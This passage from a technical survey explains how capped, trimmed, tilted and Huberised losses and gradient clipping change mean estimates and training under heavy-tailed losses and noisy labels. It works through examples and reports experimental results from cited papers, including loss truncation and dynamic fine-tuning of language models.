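A cap lowers the mean of the losses, and a worked example shows by how much. Suppose the probability that a loss exceeds x is 1/x³ for every x from 1 upward. This is a Pareto distribution, in which one loss in a thousand exceeds 10 and one in a million exceeds 100. The mean is 1.5 and σ is about 0.87. The mean of a positive quantity equals the area under the curve of these probabilities, and a cap at c cuts off the area beyond c, which is 1/(2c²). Therefore

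mean of the capped losses = 1.5 − 1/(2c²)

A cap of 2 gives 1.375, a cap of 5 gives 1.48 and a cap of 10 gives 1.495. With a fixed cap, the bias stays the same however many losses are averaged. If the cap rises with the number of losses, n, the bias shrinks toward zero. The next table compares the typical error (the root mean squared error) of the plain mean, a mean with the cap fixed at 5, and a mean with a cap of √n.

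| Number of losses | Plain mean | Cap fixed at 5 | Cap of √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.087 | 0.067 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 0.0087 | 0.021 | 0.0085 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00087 | 0.020 | 0.00086 |

For small samples, the fixed cap is the best of the three because it removes more random variation than it adds bias. Above about 850 losses it does worse than the plain mean, and with a million its error is more than twenty times as large. At that size, a confidence interval computed from the capped losses would be very narrow and would exclude the true mean. The rising cap, √n, has a bias of 1/(2n), which shrinks faster than the random error. Its typical error is hardly better than the plain mean's, because its advantage is in the rare bad samples.

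The shrinking α in Catoni's estimator works like a rising cap, and so does Aminian and colleagues' tilt, which shrinks toward zero as 1/√n. The classical theory of the trimmed mean instead held the trimmed share constant. Oliveira and colleagues recount that Stigler compared estimators on real data sets in 1977 and found that the mean with 10% trimmed from each end was among the best, which a later analysis only partly confirmed. A mean trimmed by a constant share still estimates the centre of symmetric data, but losses are seldom symmetric, because they can be very large and cannot be negative. In the Pareto example, trimming 10% from each end gives 1.34 instead of 1.5, however many losses there are.

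### When one loss in a hundred is 100

Suppose 99% of a model's losses are 1 and the other 1% are 100. The mean is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. An upper-trimmed mean that drops the largest 5% gives 1.00, and except in rare samples, it does so whether there are a hundred losses or a hundred million. A fixed cap of 10 gives 1.09, and the geometric mean is 1.05. All three are accurate measurements of quantities other than the mean, rather than bad estimates of it.

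The trimmed mean leaves out exactly what CVaR measures. The worst 5% of the losses consist of one part 100 and four parts 1, so their mean is 20.8, and

0.95 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 20.8 = 1.99

Someone who publishes the 5% trimmed mean together with the CVaR at 5% therefore loses no information about the mean.

In a small sample, a robust estimate of the mean can miss a rare failure and give the same answer as a fixed trim. With 1,000 losses in 56 blocks, about five blocks out of six contain no loss of 100, and the median-of-means is 1.00. That error is within the estimator's guarantee, which allows 0.47σ, or 4.6, since σ is 9.85 here. With 100,000 losses, each block contains about 18 of the large ones and the result is close to 2. The trimmed mean that drops nine values from each end rises from about 1.10 to about 1.98 between the same two sample sizes. Catoni's guarantee at δ = 0.001 can distinguish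 1.99 from 1.00 only with about 1,500 losses or more.

With only 100 losses, the choice of aggregate may not matter. The probability that none of them is 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. In that case, the sample mean and the largest loss are also 1.00, and finding the problem requires more items or a deliberate search for rare ones.

If some items may be outliers, more data cannot remove all uncertainty about the mean. Oliveira and colleagues also consider samples where a fraction ε of the items may be arbitrarily wrong. Their trimmed mean then has to drop an additional εn values from each end, so the trimmed share no longer shrinks to zero as n grows. For losses with finite variance, this adds a term proportional to σ√ε to the error bound, and they show that no estimator can avoid a term of this order. In the example, if up to 1% of the items may be outliers, the same data could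 come from either a model whose mean loss is 1.99 or a model whose loss is always 1 but which was scored on some bad records. The two means differ by 0.99, close to σ√ε, which is 9.85 × 0.1 = 0.985. Choosing between them requires knowing where the large losses came from.

### From one mean to the choice of a model

Training searches many candidate models for the one with the lowest mean loss, and it tends to find candidates whose estimates are low by luck. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi, 2015) proposed computing Catoni's estimate for every candidate and choosing the lowest. The guarantee must then hold for all N candidates at once, which replaces log(1/δ) with log(N/δ). With 1,000 items and δ = 0.001, the error bound rises from about 0.12σ for one candidate to about 0.21σ for a million. The corresponding bound for a million sample means is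 1,000σ. The true mean loss of the chosen model exceeds that of the best candidate by at most twice the largest error.

For infinite families of models, which most are, the proofs of Brownlees and colleagues depend on how varied the family is. They also require a known upper bound on the variance of every candidate's losses. In regression with absolute error, this means a known bound on the average squared outcome. With squared error, it means a bound on the average fourth power, which rules out many heavy-tailed outcomes. Their simulations fitted linear models with five inputs to data with Pareto errors, and the Catoni method never did worse than ordinary least squares. With the heaviest tails and 500 training examples, the excess loss of least squares (its mean loss above that of the best linear model) was about 3.2 times that of the Catoni method. Those tails were too heavy for the fourth-power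 condition, so the theory did not cover this case.

Computing a separate robust estimate for every candidate is slow. It is easier to compress or cap each loss and minimize the average, but Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky (2023) object in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* that the model with the lowest average of these limited losses may not have the lowest mean loss. For example, suppose one model has a loss of 1 on 99% of items and 100 on the rest, while another always has a loss of 1.5. The second has the lower mean, but any fixed cap between 1.5 and 51 favours the first.

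Raising the limit as the sample grows answers this objection, at least in theory. Zhang and Zhou minimize the average of compressed absolute errors in linear regression. Their bound on the excess loss contains a bias proportional to α and a random error proportional to 1/(nα). They shrink α at a rate of about 1/√n, so both terms vanish at that rate. Both inputs and outcomes may have heavy tails, provided their second moments are finite. However, the objective is not convex, and they left the design of an efficient algorithm to later work.

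They also found that if the inputs are bounded, minimizing the ordinary mean absolute error has a guarantee that requires no assumption about the outcomes, so heavy tails do no harm. Choosing the best model depends only on differences between the models' losses. For an outcome of one million, predictions of 3 and 5 have absolute errors of 999,997 and 999,995. The difference is 2, as it would be for an outcome of 10, whereas the squared errors differ by almost four million. A huge loss can therefore make an average useless as a score but still have little effect on which model has the lowest average.

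Oliveira and Resende (2023), in *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression*, use such differences to choose a model. They take the trimmed mean of the difference between each pair of models' squared errors, then choose the model whose worst comparison with any rival is the most favourable. Their error bound has the best possible dependence on the contamination fraction, but it covers only fractions below about 1% and assumes that no two models' predictions differ only on a few rare inputs. Oliveira and Resende state that the estimator is not computationally efficient, so they tested a simpler procedure. It usually beat least squares when some training outcomes had been replaced by 10,000. Least squares usually won when most inputs were zero and the contamination turned some of the others into zeros too, because the robust methods treated the few informative items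 as outliers.

Fang and colleagues extend the theory to losses with infinite variance. If the average of L^1.5 is finite but the variance is not, the error shrinks like the cube root of 1/n, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four. To make training practical, they weight each item's gradient by the slope of φ at that item's loss, so losses far from the current estimate count less. Gaïffas and Merad (2022), in *Robust supervised learning with coordinate gradient descent*, estimate the gradient itself robustly, one parameter at a time. This takes little more computation than ordinary training, but their method covers only linear models.

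### Transforming the outcomes

Taking logarithms of the outcomes and predictions before computing the loss also reduces the effect of extreme values. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) shows that this too changes the quantity being estimated. A loss function is consistent for a quantity, such as the mean, if predicting that quantity gives the lowest expected loss. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Squared error on values transformed by a function g is consistent for the quantity obtained by averaging g(outcome) and then applying the inverse of g, which the paper calls the g-transformed expectation. For the logarithm, this is the geometric mean of the outcomes.

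Suppose 99% of repairs cost $1,000 and 1% cost $100,000. Without further information about a repair, the best prediction is $1,990 under squared error, $1,000 under absolute error, and about $1,047 under squared error on the logarithms. A company that budgets $1,047 each for 10,000 repairs will set aside about $10.5 million and spend about $19.9 million. This shortfall can occur even when every recorded cost is correct and the model has learned its objective perfectly. Absolute error on the logarithms would still give a prediction of $1,000, because an increasing transformation doesn't change which cost is the median.

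Environmental scientists often transform outcomes in this way to deal with skewed data. Tyralis and Papacharalampous advise evaluators to name both the quantity they want predicted and the loss function, because two loss functions consistent for the same quantity can still rank imperfect models differently.

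## Training with capped, clipped and trimmed losses

A training algorithm lowers the aggregate in many small steps. At each step it computes the aggregate's gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the aggregate fastest, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. This gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the per-item losses. An extreme item therefore affects training through its weight and its own gradient, and an item with a huge loss has no effect on a step if either is zero.

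### What each aggregate does to the gradient

Suppose the aggregate is the average of h(L_i) for some function h, such as the logarithm. By the chain rule, its gradient is

(h′(L_1) × gradient of L_1 + … + h′(L_n) × gradient of L_n) / n

where h′ is the slope of h. Apart from the common factor 1/n, an item's gradient weight is therefore the slope of h at its loss. For a cap, the slope is 1 below the limit and 0 above it. Trimming gives weight 1 to the items it keeps and 0 to the others. The table compares these weights with those of the tilted loss for three sizes of loss.

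| Aggregate | Gradient weight | L = 0.2 | L = 2 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of log L | 1/L | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Mean of log(1 + L) | 1/(1 + L) | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Losses capped at 5 | 1 below the cap, 0 above | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest loss trimmed | 1 if kept, 0 if trimmed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tilted loss, t = −1 | proportional to e^(−L) | 0.82 | 0.14 | two in a billion |

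An item's pull on the model is its weight times the size of its gradient, which depends on the loss function. With squared error, the gradient grows in proportion to the error, so a mistyped outcome that is 333 units off pulls 333 times as hard as one that is 1 unit off. With NLL, the gradient is bounded with respect to the logits, which are the scores a classifier computes for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their sum. If p is the probability of the correct class, the gradient with respect to that class's logit has size 1 − p, which never exceeds 1, so a loss of 20 pulls on that logit about as hard as a loss of 7. In the Model A example, the tenth item accounts for 92% of the mean loss but only about 38% of the total pull on the correct logits.

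A hard cap can do more damage in training than in scoring. An untrained classifier with 1,000 classes gives each class a probability of about 0.001, so every item starts with a loss of about 6.9. With a cap at 5, every item's gradient would be zero and training could not begin.

### Huber's loss and extreme inputs

Peter Huber's loss from 1964 limits the pull of a large error without reducing it to zero. For an error r and a threshold τ, it is

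r²/2 if |r| ≤ τ, and τ|r| − τ²/2 otherwise

The slope of the loss is r for small errors and stays at τ or −τ for large ones, which is the same as clipping the slope of the squared error. With τ = 1, the temperature that is off by 333 contributes a slope of size 1.

However, a force of 1 on the prediction can be a much larger force on a parameter. For example, if a model predicts the outcome as a slope times the input, the best slope for a hundred items with input 1 and outcome 1 is 1. Adding an item with input 1 and outcome 1,000 raises the slope to 10.9 under squared error but only to 1.01 under the Huber loss. If the added item instead has input 1,000 and outcome 0, both losses give a slope of 0.0001.

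The Huber loss fails in this case because the gradient for the slope is the limited error times the input. At the correct slope, the bad item contributes 1 × 1,000 to the gradient, while the hundred good items together can contribute at most 100. Training therefore lowers the line until it passes close to the bad item, whose error is then only 0.1, smaller than that of any good item. Statisticians call items with extreme inputs leverage points. Such items probably explain why the Huber loss helped so little in the house-price test by Li, Beirami and colleagues, who had multiplied the inputs of the bad examples by 100.

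### Clipping as a change of loss

Gradient clipping scales any gradient longer than a set threshold down to that length, without changing its direction. Engineers introduced it to keep training stable. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that it does not in general protect a model from wrong labels, even though it limits the effect of any one step.

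Their proof concerns linear classifiers with two classes, trained on one item at a time. The classifier computes a score from the input x, and the margin is the score times the label, +1 or −1, so a positive margin means a correct answer. For two classes, the NLL is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)). The length of an item's gradient is (1 − p) times the length of x. Clipping reduces any gradient length above τ to τ, which gives the gradient of a loss that is linear in the margin, with slope −τ divided by the length of x. Clipping a linear model's gradients is therefore equivalent to training on a loss that follows the logistic curve down to a certain margin and continues as a straight line below it. If all inputs have the same length, the line begins at the same margin for every item. Menon and colleagues call this version the Huberised loss.

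Minimizing the Huberised loss on clean data still leads to the right classifications. But the loss is still convex and has no upper limit. In 2010, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio showed that for a wide range of convex losses, there are datasets on which random label errors make the linear classifier that minimizes the loss no better than guessing. Menon and colleagues applied this result to the Huberised loss.

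The construction needs only three points and their mirror images. The points (1, 0), (γ, 5γ) and (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number such as 1/24, have positive labels, and the mirror images have negative ones. Half of all items lie at (γ, −γ) or its mirror image. The sign of the first coordinate always gives the correct label, so on clean data, training can keep raising the weight on that coordinate, and every loss goes to zero. If some labels are flipped at random, the mislabeled items at (1, 0) have a loss that grows with this weight, so the weight settles at a moderate value. The points near the origin then still have margins close to zero and continue to affect training. Each item at (γ, 5γ) pushes the second weight up five times as hard as an item at (γ, −γ) pushes it down, and there are only twice as many of the latter, so the second weight rises. With γ = 1/24 and 20% of labels flipped,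 the mean logistic loss is lowest at weights of about 1.6 and 3.2. The score at (γ, −γ) is then (1.6 − 3.2)/24, which is negative, so the model misclassifies the items at this point and its mirror image, and accuracy is 50%.

Strictly, the result covers the Huberised loss and not clipping itself, because the three points have different lengths (1, 0.21 and 0.06) and clipping would limit their gradients unequally. It is also a worst case, and Menon and colleagues expect less harm with ordinary data and nonlinear models.

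Their remedy applies the limit at a different place. As a function of the probability p, the NLL has a slope of −1/p, which becomes enormous as p approaches zero. Limiting this slope to τ gives the partially Huberised loss:

−log p if p > 1/τ, and 1 + log τ − τp otherwise

For τ = 10 and p = 0.001, this loss is 3.29, close to its upper limit of 1 + log τ = 3.30, while the NLL is 6.91. The gradient on the correct logit has magnitude τ × p × (1 − p), or about 0.01, compared with about 1 under NLL. An item with p below 1/τ has a gradient weight of τp. Because p = e^(−L), where L is the NLL, this weight falls exponentially as the NLL rises, as it does under a tilt of −1.

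Since the loss of a flipped label is now bounded, training can again raise the first weight without limit. Menon and colleagues prove that, under random label errors, the best classifier for clean data has a mean loss on the noisy data that exceeds the lowest possible mean loss by at most a constant. With the logistic loss, this gap can be infinite. However, a bounded gap in loss doesn't ensure an accurate classifier.

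The bounded loss also resists leverage points. In another test, Menon and colleagues fitted a classifier with a single parameter to 10,000 ordinary points centred one unit from zero and 50 wrongly labelled points centred 200 units out. When the parameter is zero, the 50 outliers contribute as much to the gradient as all the ordinary points combined, because 50 × 200 equals 10,000 × 1. The logistic and Huberised losses had their minimum at zero, which makes the classifier useless, while the partially Huberised loss was largely unaffected.

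However, the model's outputs are no longer reliable probabilities. With two classes and τ = 10, a model whose prediction is right more than 10 times out of 11 minimizes its expected loss by assigning that prediction a probability of 1. Menon and colleagues note that the outputs need rescaling before they can be interpreted as probabilities.

### Losses with a constant sum

Some losses tolerate random label errors exactly. Suppose there are K classes, and each label has a probability ε of being replaced by one of the other K − 1, all equally likely. This is symmetric label noise. Write L(k) for the loss of a prediction if the label is k. If the true class is y, the expected loss with the noisy label is

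(1 − ε) × L(y) + ε/(K − 1) × (sum of L(k) over all k except y)

If the losses over all K classes always add up to the same constant C, whatever the prediction, the last sum is C − L(y), and the expression becomes

(1 − εK/(K − 1)) × L(y) + εC/(K − 1)

The second term does not depend on the model. As long as ε is below (K − 1)/K, the first term is a positive multiple of the clean loss, so the model with the lowest mean loss on noisy labels also has the lowest mean loss on clean ones. With ten classes and 60% of labels wrong, the multiple is one third, so the noise shrinks the differences in mean loss between models to a third of their clean size. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) credits Aritra Ghosh and co-workers with first showing this for more than two classes.

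Mean absolute error has the required property. For a classifier, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the rest), which equals 2(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the labelled class. Because the probabilities add up to 1, summing this loss over all K possible labels gives a constant, 2(K − 1). The sum of the NLLs over all labels varies with the prediction. It is smallest when all classes have the same probability and grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero, so noisy labels discourage confident predictions.

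The loss 1 − p, which is half the absolute error, is hard to train with. Its gradient with respect to the correct logit has magnitude p(1 − p). A network with 100 classes starts with p near 0.01, so this gradient is initially about a hundredth of the one under NLL. When Menon and colleagues tested the loss on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it reached an accuracy of only 12.1% even with perfect labels, compared with 66.6% for NLL.

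Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise in 2018, the generalized cross-entropy:

(1 − p^α)/α, with α between 0 and 1

The loss (1 − p^α)/α approaches the NLL as α approaches 0 and equals 1 − p at α = 1. Its gradient is p^α times the NLL's. Minimizing its mean over a whole data set is equivalent to minimizing the tilted loss of the NLLs at t = −α, because both maximize the average of p^α. The next table compares gradients with respect to the correct logit.

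| Loss | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Partially Huberised, τ = 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, α = 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 1 − p | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

All three alternatives to NLL have their largest gradients on items where the model is uncertain. Their gradients are close to zero on items where the model gives the label a very low probability, whether the label is wrong or is correct but not yet learned.

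### Experiments with wrong labels

Menon and colleagues trained networks on photographs after changing up to 60% of the training labels at random, and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, rewrote the code from scratch and repeated the experiments. The table gives both teams' results with 60% wrong labels, each averaged over three runs. Both teams clipped at 0.1 and, for the partially Huberised NLL, set τ to 2 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100.

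| Training loss | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, replication | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 40.6% | 44.0% | 11.4% | 26.7% |
| NLL with gradient clipping | 44.2% | 67.6% | 9.0% | 12.9% |
| 1 − p | 69.3% | 58.6% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 60.0% | 53.3% | 29.9% | 40.3% |
| Partially Huberised NLL | 72.2% | 73.2% | 18.5% | 24.3% |
| Partially Huberised generalized cross-entropy | 62.6% | 54.3% | 31.5% | 42.2% |

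On CIFAR-10, the partially Huberised NLL came first in both studies. The results differed most for clipping, which scored 44.2% in the original study and 67.6% in the replication, where it came second. A clipping threshold that helps on one data set can greatly reduce accuracy on another. On CIFAR-100, the same threshold gave only 23.5% accuracy even with perfect labels, compared with 75.4% for plain NLL.

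The partially Huberised NLL also did worse than plain NLL at every noise level in the replication on CIFAR-100. With perfect labels, its accuracy was 60.6%, against 75.4% for plain NLL. Mizrahi and colleagues then raised τ from 10 to 50. Accuracy with perfect labels returned to 75.4%, and with 40% wrong labels it was 49.1%, compared with 45.8% for plain NLL. With 60% wrong labels, the difference was only 0.2 points. The lower τ probably did worse because of the number of classes. With τ = 10, an item's gradient weight is reduced whenever p is below 0.1, and in an untrained network with 100 classes, p starts near 0.01 for every item.

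On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the original study reported 91.1% for NLL and 9.6% for the loss 1 − p at 60% noise. The replication got 98.0% and 97.6%, so the methods hardly differ on this data set. Mizrahi and colleagues learned from the original team that the paper had misreported several settings. The published threshold for the Huberised logistic loss was 1, which would have had no effect because the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1. On the Long and Servedio data, the replication could not reproduce the published figure at 45% noise, but at 20% it got nearly the same results. The partially Huberised loss always classified perfectly, and the other two losses did no better than chance.

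Random errors are the easiest kind. Wei and colleagues also tested asymmetric errors, in which labels move only to a similar class (truck to car, for example), errors that depend on the individual image, and real mistakes by human annotators. Their own method, LogitClip, limits the model's outputs, despite a name that suggests gradients. If an item's vector of logits is longer than a threshold, the method shrinks it before the softmax but keeps its direction, and so the predicted class. If no logit can exceed τ in size, the NLL for K classes must lie between

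log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−2τ)) and log(1 + (K − 1)e^(2τ))

For ten classes and τ = 2, these limits are 0.15 and 6.2. A smaller τ lowers the upper limit but raises the lower one, so a model with a very small τ has a substantial loss even on items it classifies correctly, and it underfits.

Their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, were:

| Training loss | Random, 20% | Random, 50% | Asymmetric | Image-dependent | Human errors |
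|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 86.7% | 70.9% | 78.3% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Mean absolute error | 88.9% | 75.7% | 56.7% | 53.9% | 53.3% |
| Partially Huberised NLL | 90.9% | 74.1% | 81.3% | 75.1% | 76.6% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 90.6% | 85.5% | 79.4% | 87.6% | 81.4% |
| NLL with LogitClip | 91.6% | 84.4% | 86.9% | 86.7% | 82.1% |

Mean absolute error beats NLL on random errors, as the derivation predicts. It falls 14 to 22 points behind on the other three kinds, which its guarantee doesn't cover, though slow learning may also have contributed. LogitClip improves on NLL everywhere, but it clearly beats generalized cross-entropy only on asymmetric errors. The comparison somewhat favours LogitClip, because Wei and colleagues tuned its threshold on validation data but left generalized cross-entropy's α at the recommended 0.7. On CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong, generalized cross-entropy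 collapsed to 9.1%, but it had reached 40.3% with even more noise in the replication by Mizrahi and colleagues, which used a different network.

LogitClip improves accuracy less on data with naturally occurring label errors and many classes. On CIFAR-100 with human labeling errors, accuracy rose from 55.7% to 58.6%. On WebVision, a data set of photographs collected from the web, the best accuracy rose from 62.6% to 65.1%.

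Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, argue against a fixed clipping threshold because the gradients of clean and mislabelled items change during training. A loose threshold eventually stops limiting the mislabelled items, and a strict one slows learning from the clean ones. At every step, their method fits two bell curves to the NLLs and takes the one with the lower mean to represent the clean items. It then sets the limit on the slope 1/p so that the ratio of the mislabelled items' average clipped gradient to that of the clean items equals a preset value.

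Averaged over five kinds of noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 60.4% with a fixed threshold and 74.0% with the moving one. Almost all of this gain came from three of the five. Accuracy rose from 44.2% to 78.3% with image-dependent errors, but only from 79.8% to 81.5% with human errors. A simpler way of moving the threshold did slightly better on human errors. The method assumes that mislabelled items have higher losses than clean ones, so it also limits the influence of correctly labelled items that are hard to learn.

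### Fitting, trimming and refitting

Trimming during training means finding the model and the set of kept items together, so that the total loss on the kept items is as small as possible. For linear regression, the solution has a breakdown point of one half in large samples. Finding it exactly is intractable in general, since there are far too many subsets to try. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, use an approximation that alternates between two easy steps:

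1. Fit the model to all items.
2. Keep a fixed share of items, those with the lowest current losses.
3. Refit the model to the kept items, and return to step 2.

If each refit finds the best model for its items, neither refitting nor reselecting items can raise the trimmed loss, so the loss falls until it stops changing. The procedure may still stop at a poor solution, because the first fit determines the initial selection. An item left out in one round can return in the next if its loss has fallen.

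Shen and Sanghavi prove that the procedure converges for linear regression when only the outcomes are wrong, the inputs are well behaved, the share of clean data is large enough, and the share of data kept is smaller than the clean share. With high probability, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, until that distance reaches a floor that depends on the ordinary noise in the outcomes. More data doesn't remove this floor. If the data instead mix several populations, each with its own linear relationship, the procedure can converge to any population whose share of the data is larger than the share kept, if the first fit is close enough to it, so which items count as outliers depends on the starting point.

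They then tested it on CIFAR-10 with random label errors and with systematic ones, where all mislabelled items of a class get the same wrong label. They set the share of items to keep five percentage points below the true share of clean items. The oracle is again a model trained only on clean items.

| Errors | Clean share | All items | Trimmed | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30% | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% |
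| Random | 50% | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| Random | 70% | 73.6% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Random | 90% | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Systematic | 60% | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| Systematic | 70% | 73.5% | 87.1% | 90.7% |
| Systematic | 90% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 91.7% |

When at least 70% of labels are clean, trimming recovers most of the accuracy lost to label errors. These results require a fairly good estimate of the clean share. Developers seldom know it, although Shen and Sanghavi suggest choosing it by cross-validation. In a test on a small sample of MNIST with only 30% clean labels, setting the kept share 15 percentage points too low reduced accuracy to 68.0%, compared with 80.9% when training on all the data.

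Trimming also depends on bad items having larger losses than good ones, but a large enough neural network can fit every item, including those with random labels. All the losses are then close to zero, and their order no longer indicates which labels are wrong. The trimmed loss is near its minimum for almost any choice of items, so minimizing it does not favor the clean ones. Trimming therefore needs a further constraint to keep the network from fitting the bad items before they are removed.

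Shen and Sanghavi observed that networks become accurate on clean items earlier than on bad ones, so in the first four rounds they stopped training early and ranked the items at that point. They then ran four rounds of full training, each starting from new random parameters so that the network retained nothing learned from items they had since trimmed. In their tests with planted images, filtering worked poorly without early stopping. They left open why networks learn clean items first and when networks fail to do so.

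### Clipping each example or the whole batch

Training algorithms compute each step from a batch of items. Developers of differentially private models clip each item's gradient before averaging, to limit what a model can reveal about any one person. Standard training code instead averages the gradients first and clips the result, which protects much less against a single bad item.

Suppose that in a batch of 64 items, 63 have gradients of length 0.1 that all point in the same direction, and one has a gradient of length 100 at right angles to them. In the average gradient, the ordinary items contribute 0.098 and the extreme item 1.56. Clipping the average to length 1 multiplies both contributions by 0.64, which leaves 0.063 and 0.998, so the step is still almost entirely in the extreme item's direction. Clipping each item's gradient to length 1 before averaging leaves the ordinary contribution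 at 0.098 and cuts the extreme one to 0.016.

Per-example clipping applies to the whole gradient, including the factor that comes from the input, so unlike the Huber loss it also limits leverage. In the example with the input of 1,000, it would cap the bad item's gradient at 1, and with a hundred good items the slope would settle at 0.99. Batch clipping scales all items in a batch by the same factor, so it doesn't change their relative weights. Menon and colleagues point out that batch clipping is not equivalent to any simple change of the loss, but both their image experiments and those of Mizrahi and colleagues used it. The theory of Huberised losses therefore cannot directly explain the 67.6% in the replication. A threshold as low as 0.1 may simply have slowed training enough to keep the network from memorizing the wrong labels.

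Batch clipping can take effect on nearly every training step, which is another reason not to regard it as protection against rare items. Kirouane (2026), in *Does the Mixer Matter?*, logged the gradient length at every step of 32 training runs of small Greek and English language models, with a clipping threshold of 1. After the initial warm-up, the gradient exceeded the threshold on 98.7% to 99.99% of steps, depending on the run. Median lengths were between 2.6 and 3.6, so clipping typically shrank the gradient to between 28% and 38% of its length. Kirouane adds that AdamW, the training algorithm used, normalizes the size of its updates anyway, so shrinking all gradients by a nearly constant factor may change little.

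Clipping limited the influence of rare spikes, so the batch with the longest gradient, which measured 385, had no more influence than any other. But nearly every step was clipped, and only about one in 2,800 was a spike, which Kirouane defines as a gradient more than five times the recent median. The models had at most 759 million parameters, and Kirouane suspects that the small batches of 8,192 tokens contributed to the long gradients, so clipping may be less frequent in larger training runs.

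## Giving less weight to improbable tokens in language models

A language model writes text one token at a time. To adapt a pretrained model to a task such as solving mathematics problems, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to lower the NLL of those answers. The NLL of an answer is the sum of the NLLs of its tokens, and a worked solution can have thousands of them, so the item that can dominate training is a single token.

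The gradient of NLL with respect to a token's own logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.99 to each of 900 tokens in a solution and 0.01 to each of the other 100. The magnitudes add up to 9 for the probable tokens and 99 for the improbable ones, so the improbable tokens account for 92% of the total. Some of them may be mistakes or arbitrary choices of wording, and others may be what the developers want to teach, but NLL gives them all the same weight.

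### Trimming whole texts

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, limited the influence of whole texts before others tried this with tokens. They read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a standard data set for training models to write news headlines, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text they summarized. For example, one text announced a new Microsoft operating system, and its headline added that the release would be on Thursday. A model can give a headline like this a high probability only by learning to invent dates. The headlines with added facts had an average NLL of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest, and made up more than 80% of the headlines with an NLL above 40.

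Kang and Hashimoto's method, loss truncation, is a form of trimming. Training starts on all the data, because early losses don't indicate which texts are bad and because the model can still learn grammar from a headline with an invented date. The algorithm then estimates a quantile of the losses from the last 10,000 examples and skips every example whose loss exceeds it. Kang and Hashimoto report that the resulting summaries were rated more factually accurate than those of competing methods and as accurate as human-written ones.

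They also prove an upper bound on the total variation distance between the model's output and human writing. This distance is 0 if no test could tell the two apart and 1 if a test could do so every time. Suppose a model fits 90% of the texts perfectly and gives the other 10% a probability of zero. Its mean NLL is infinite, although the distance is only 0.1. With that 10% trimmed, the bound is 0.46.

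Trimming whole texts is crude, however, because dropping a headline over one invented "Thursday" also removes all its other words from training. Long headlines are also more likely than short ones to exceed the limit, even if every word in them is sound, because a headline's NLL is the sum of its tokens' NLLs.

### Multiplying each loss by the token's probability

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed dynamic fine-tuning, a one-line code change that multiplies each token's NLL by the token's current probability p and treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient with respect to the correct token's logit then has magnitude p(1 − p), the same as for the loss 1 − p.

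Their argument comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. They show that the gradient of supervised fine-tuning equals that of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/probability for an exact copy of the reference answer and zero for anything else. They blame the factor 1/probability for unstable training and poor results on new problems, and multiplying by the probability cancels it.

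The algebra is correct, but the factor is less dangerous than it looks. A model that gives an answer a probability of one in a million would write it about once in a million attempts, so a reward of a million only gives that answer the same influence as any other in the data. The gradient on each logit still never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Whether that influence is too large has to be tested experimentally.

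Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions, and tested them on five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on mathematics, had an average accuracy of 21.3% before fine-tuning, 23.6% after standard fine-tuning and 37.2% after dynamic fine-tuning. On problems from the AIME, a difficult competition, standard fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 6.7% to 2.5%, while dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 8.6%. The gain over standard fine-tuning was smallest for LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small general model, which averaged 3.2% with standard fine-tuning and 4.7% with dynamic fine-tuning.

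Dynamic fine-tuning does the opposite of the focal loss, a popular objective from image recognition that reduces the weight of items the model already gets right. Wu and colleagues justify this by arguing that large pretrained models are now more likely to memorize their training data than to learn too little from it, though that can't be equally true of every task.

### A family of objectives and a threshold

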